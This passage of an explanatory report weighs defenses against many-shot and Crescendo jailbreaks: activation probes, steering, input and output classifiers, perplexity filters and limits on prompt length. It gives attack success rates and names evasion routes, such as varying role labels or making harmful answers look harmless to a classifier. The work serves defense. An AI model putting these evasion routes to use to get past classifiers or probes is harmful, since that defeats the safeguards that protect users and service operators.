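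They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that uses no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite scores. It usually did better than chance with no conversation in the prompt, but worse than chance on questions relevant to a long conversation. After a conversation, it was not consistently reliable even for general facts.

Replayed scripts had much the same effect as live conversations, so a host can't assume that invented dialogue won't mislead a probe just because the model didn't write that dialogue. Steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A limit on activations could fail in the same way if its direction came from short prompts.

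These experiments tested factuality, not harmfulness. A harmfulness probe might be more stable, since Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A host could test this by training a probe on short and long prompts, then checking its errors on attacks and harmless conversations of lengths not used in training.

The causal mask also helps probes detect many-shot attacks, because the activations at the first harmful question don't depend on the hundreds of examples after it. A probe that works on short prompts should therefore work there too, but the host would need to run it throughout the prompt, not just at the final request. Probing early in the prompt would be less useful against Crescendo, where the early questions look harmless.

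### Separate classifiers

An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user receives it. They run outside the model, so they don't depend on the model to refuse or on directions in its activations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses both.

Anthropic reported in 2024 that classifying and modifying prompts worked better against many-shot attacks than fine-tuning did. In one case, this reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic also said it was watching for variations that might evade detection. For example, a classifier that looks only for repeated user and assistant labels would miss attacks that use other labels.

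Perplexity filters are poorly suited to stopping many-shot attacks. They block prompts to which a language model gives a low probability, which can catch nonsense suffixes, but many-shot prompts consist of ordinary sentences. In Chen and colleagues' tests, such a filter lowered average attack success on Llama only from 76.7% to 68.3% and added about 0.9 seconds per 64-shot query. It also needs token probabilities, so the researchers did not use it with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

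If an output classifier reads only the final request and the answer, the examples in the long prompt can't directly affect its classification. An input classifier has to read enough of the prompt to find the attack. If it is a language model and reads all the examples, they might influence it too, unless its training prevents this.

Suppose a many-shot attack gets a harmful answer 60% of the time, and an output classifier catches 95% of harmful answers generally. If the classifier does as well on many-shot answers, only 3% of the attacks succeed. An attacker who can make an answer look harmless to the classifier could succeed much more often.

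Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many users. A service might receive a million requests a day, of which 1,000 lead to harmful answers. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others would stop 950 harmful answers and 4,995 harmless ones. Raising the cut-off for blocking would reduce the false alarms but let more harmful answers through. The classifier also takes time to run, and an output classifier must either delay the answer until it is complete or judge it while the model is still writing.

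### Limits on prompt length

Anthropic said that shortening the context window would be the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely. It preferred other solutions because users would lose the benefits of long inputs, such as asking questions about a long document or a large body of code.

The limit on prompt length would have to be very low. Anthropic's 205-shot prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per example. Claude 2.0 refused nearly every malicious request after 8 or fewer examples. Eight examples of that length take up roughly 2,700 tokens, less than the 4,000-token context windows common at the start of 2023.

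Short context windows did not protect weaker models. Wei and colleagues attacked Vicuna and Llama 2 within a limit of 4,096 tokens. With ten examples, the attack succeeded on 87% of AdvBench requests to Vicuna and 58% of those to Llama 2. GPT-4, which had room for 20 examples, answered 81% of them.

A moderate limit on prompt length could still help some models that become vulnerable near the end of their context window. In Kim and colleagues' tests with an ordinary instruction, stopping at half the maximum length would have prevented most of the rise in attack success. But in one test with short examples totalling only about 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered most requests. A limit based on one kind of example can therefore leave a model vulnerable to another.
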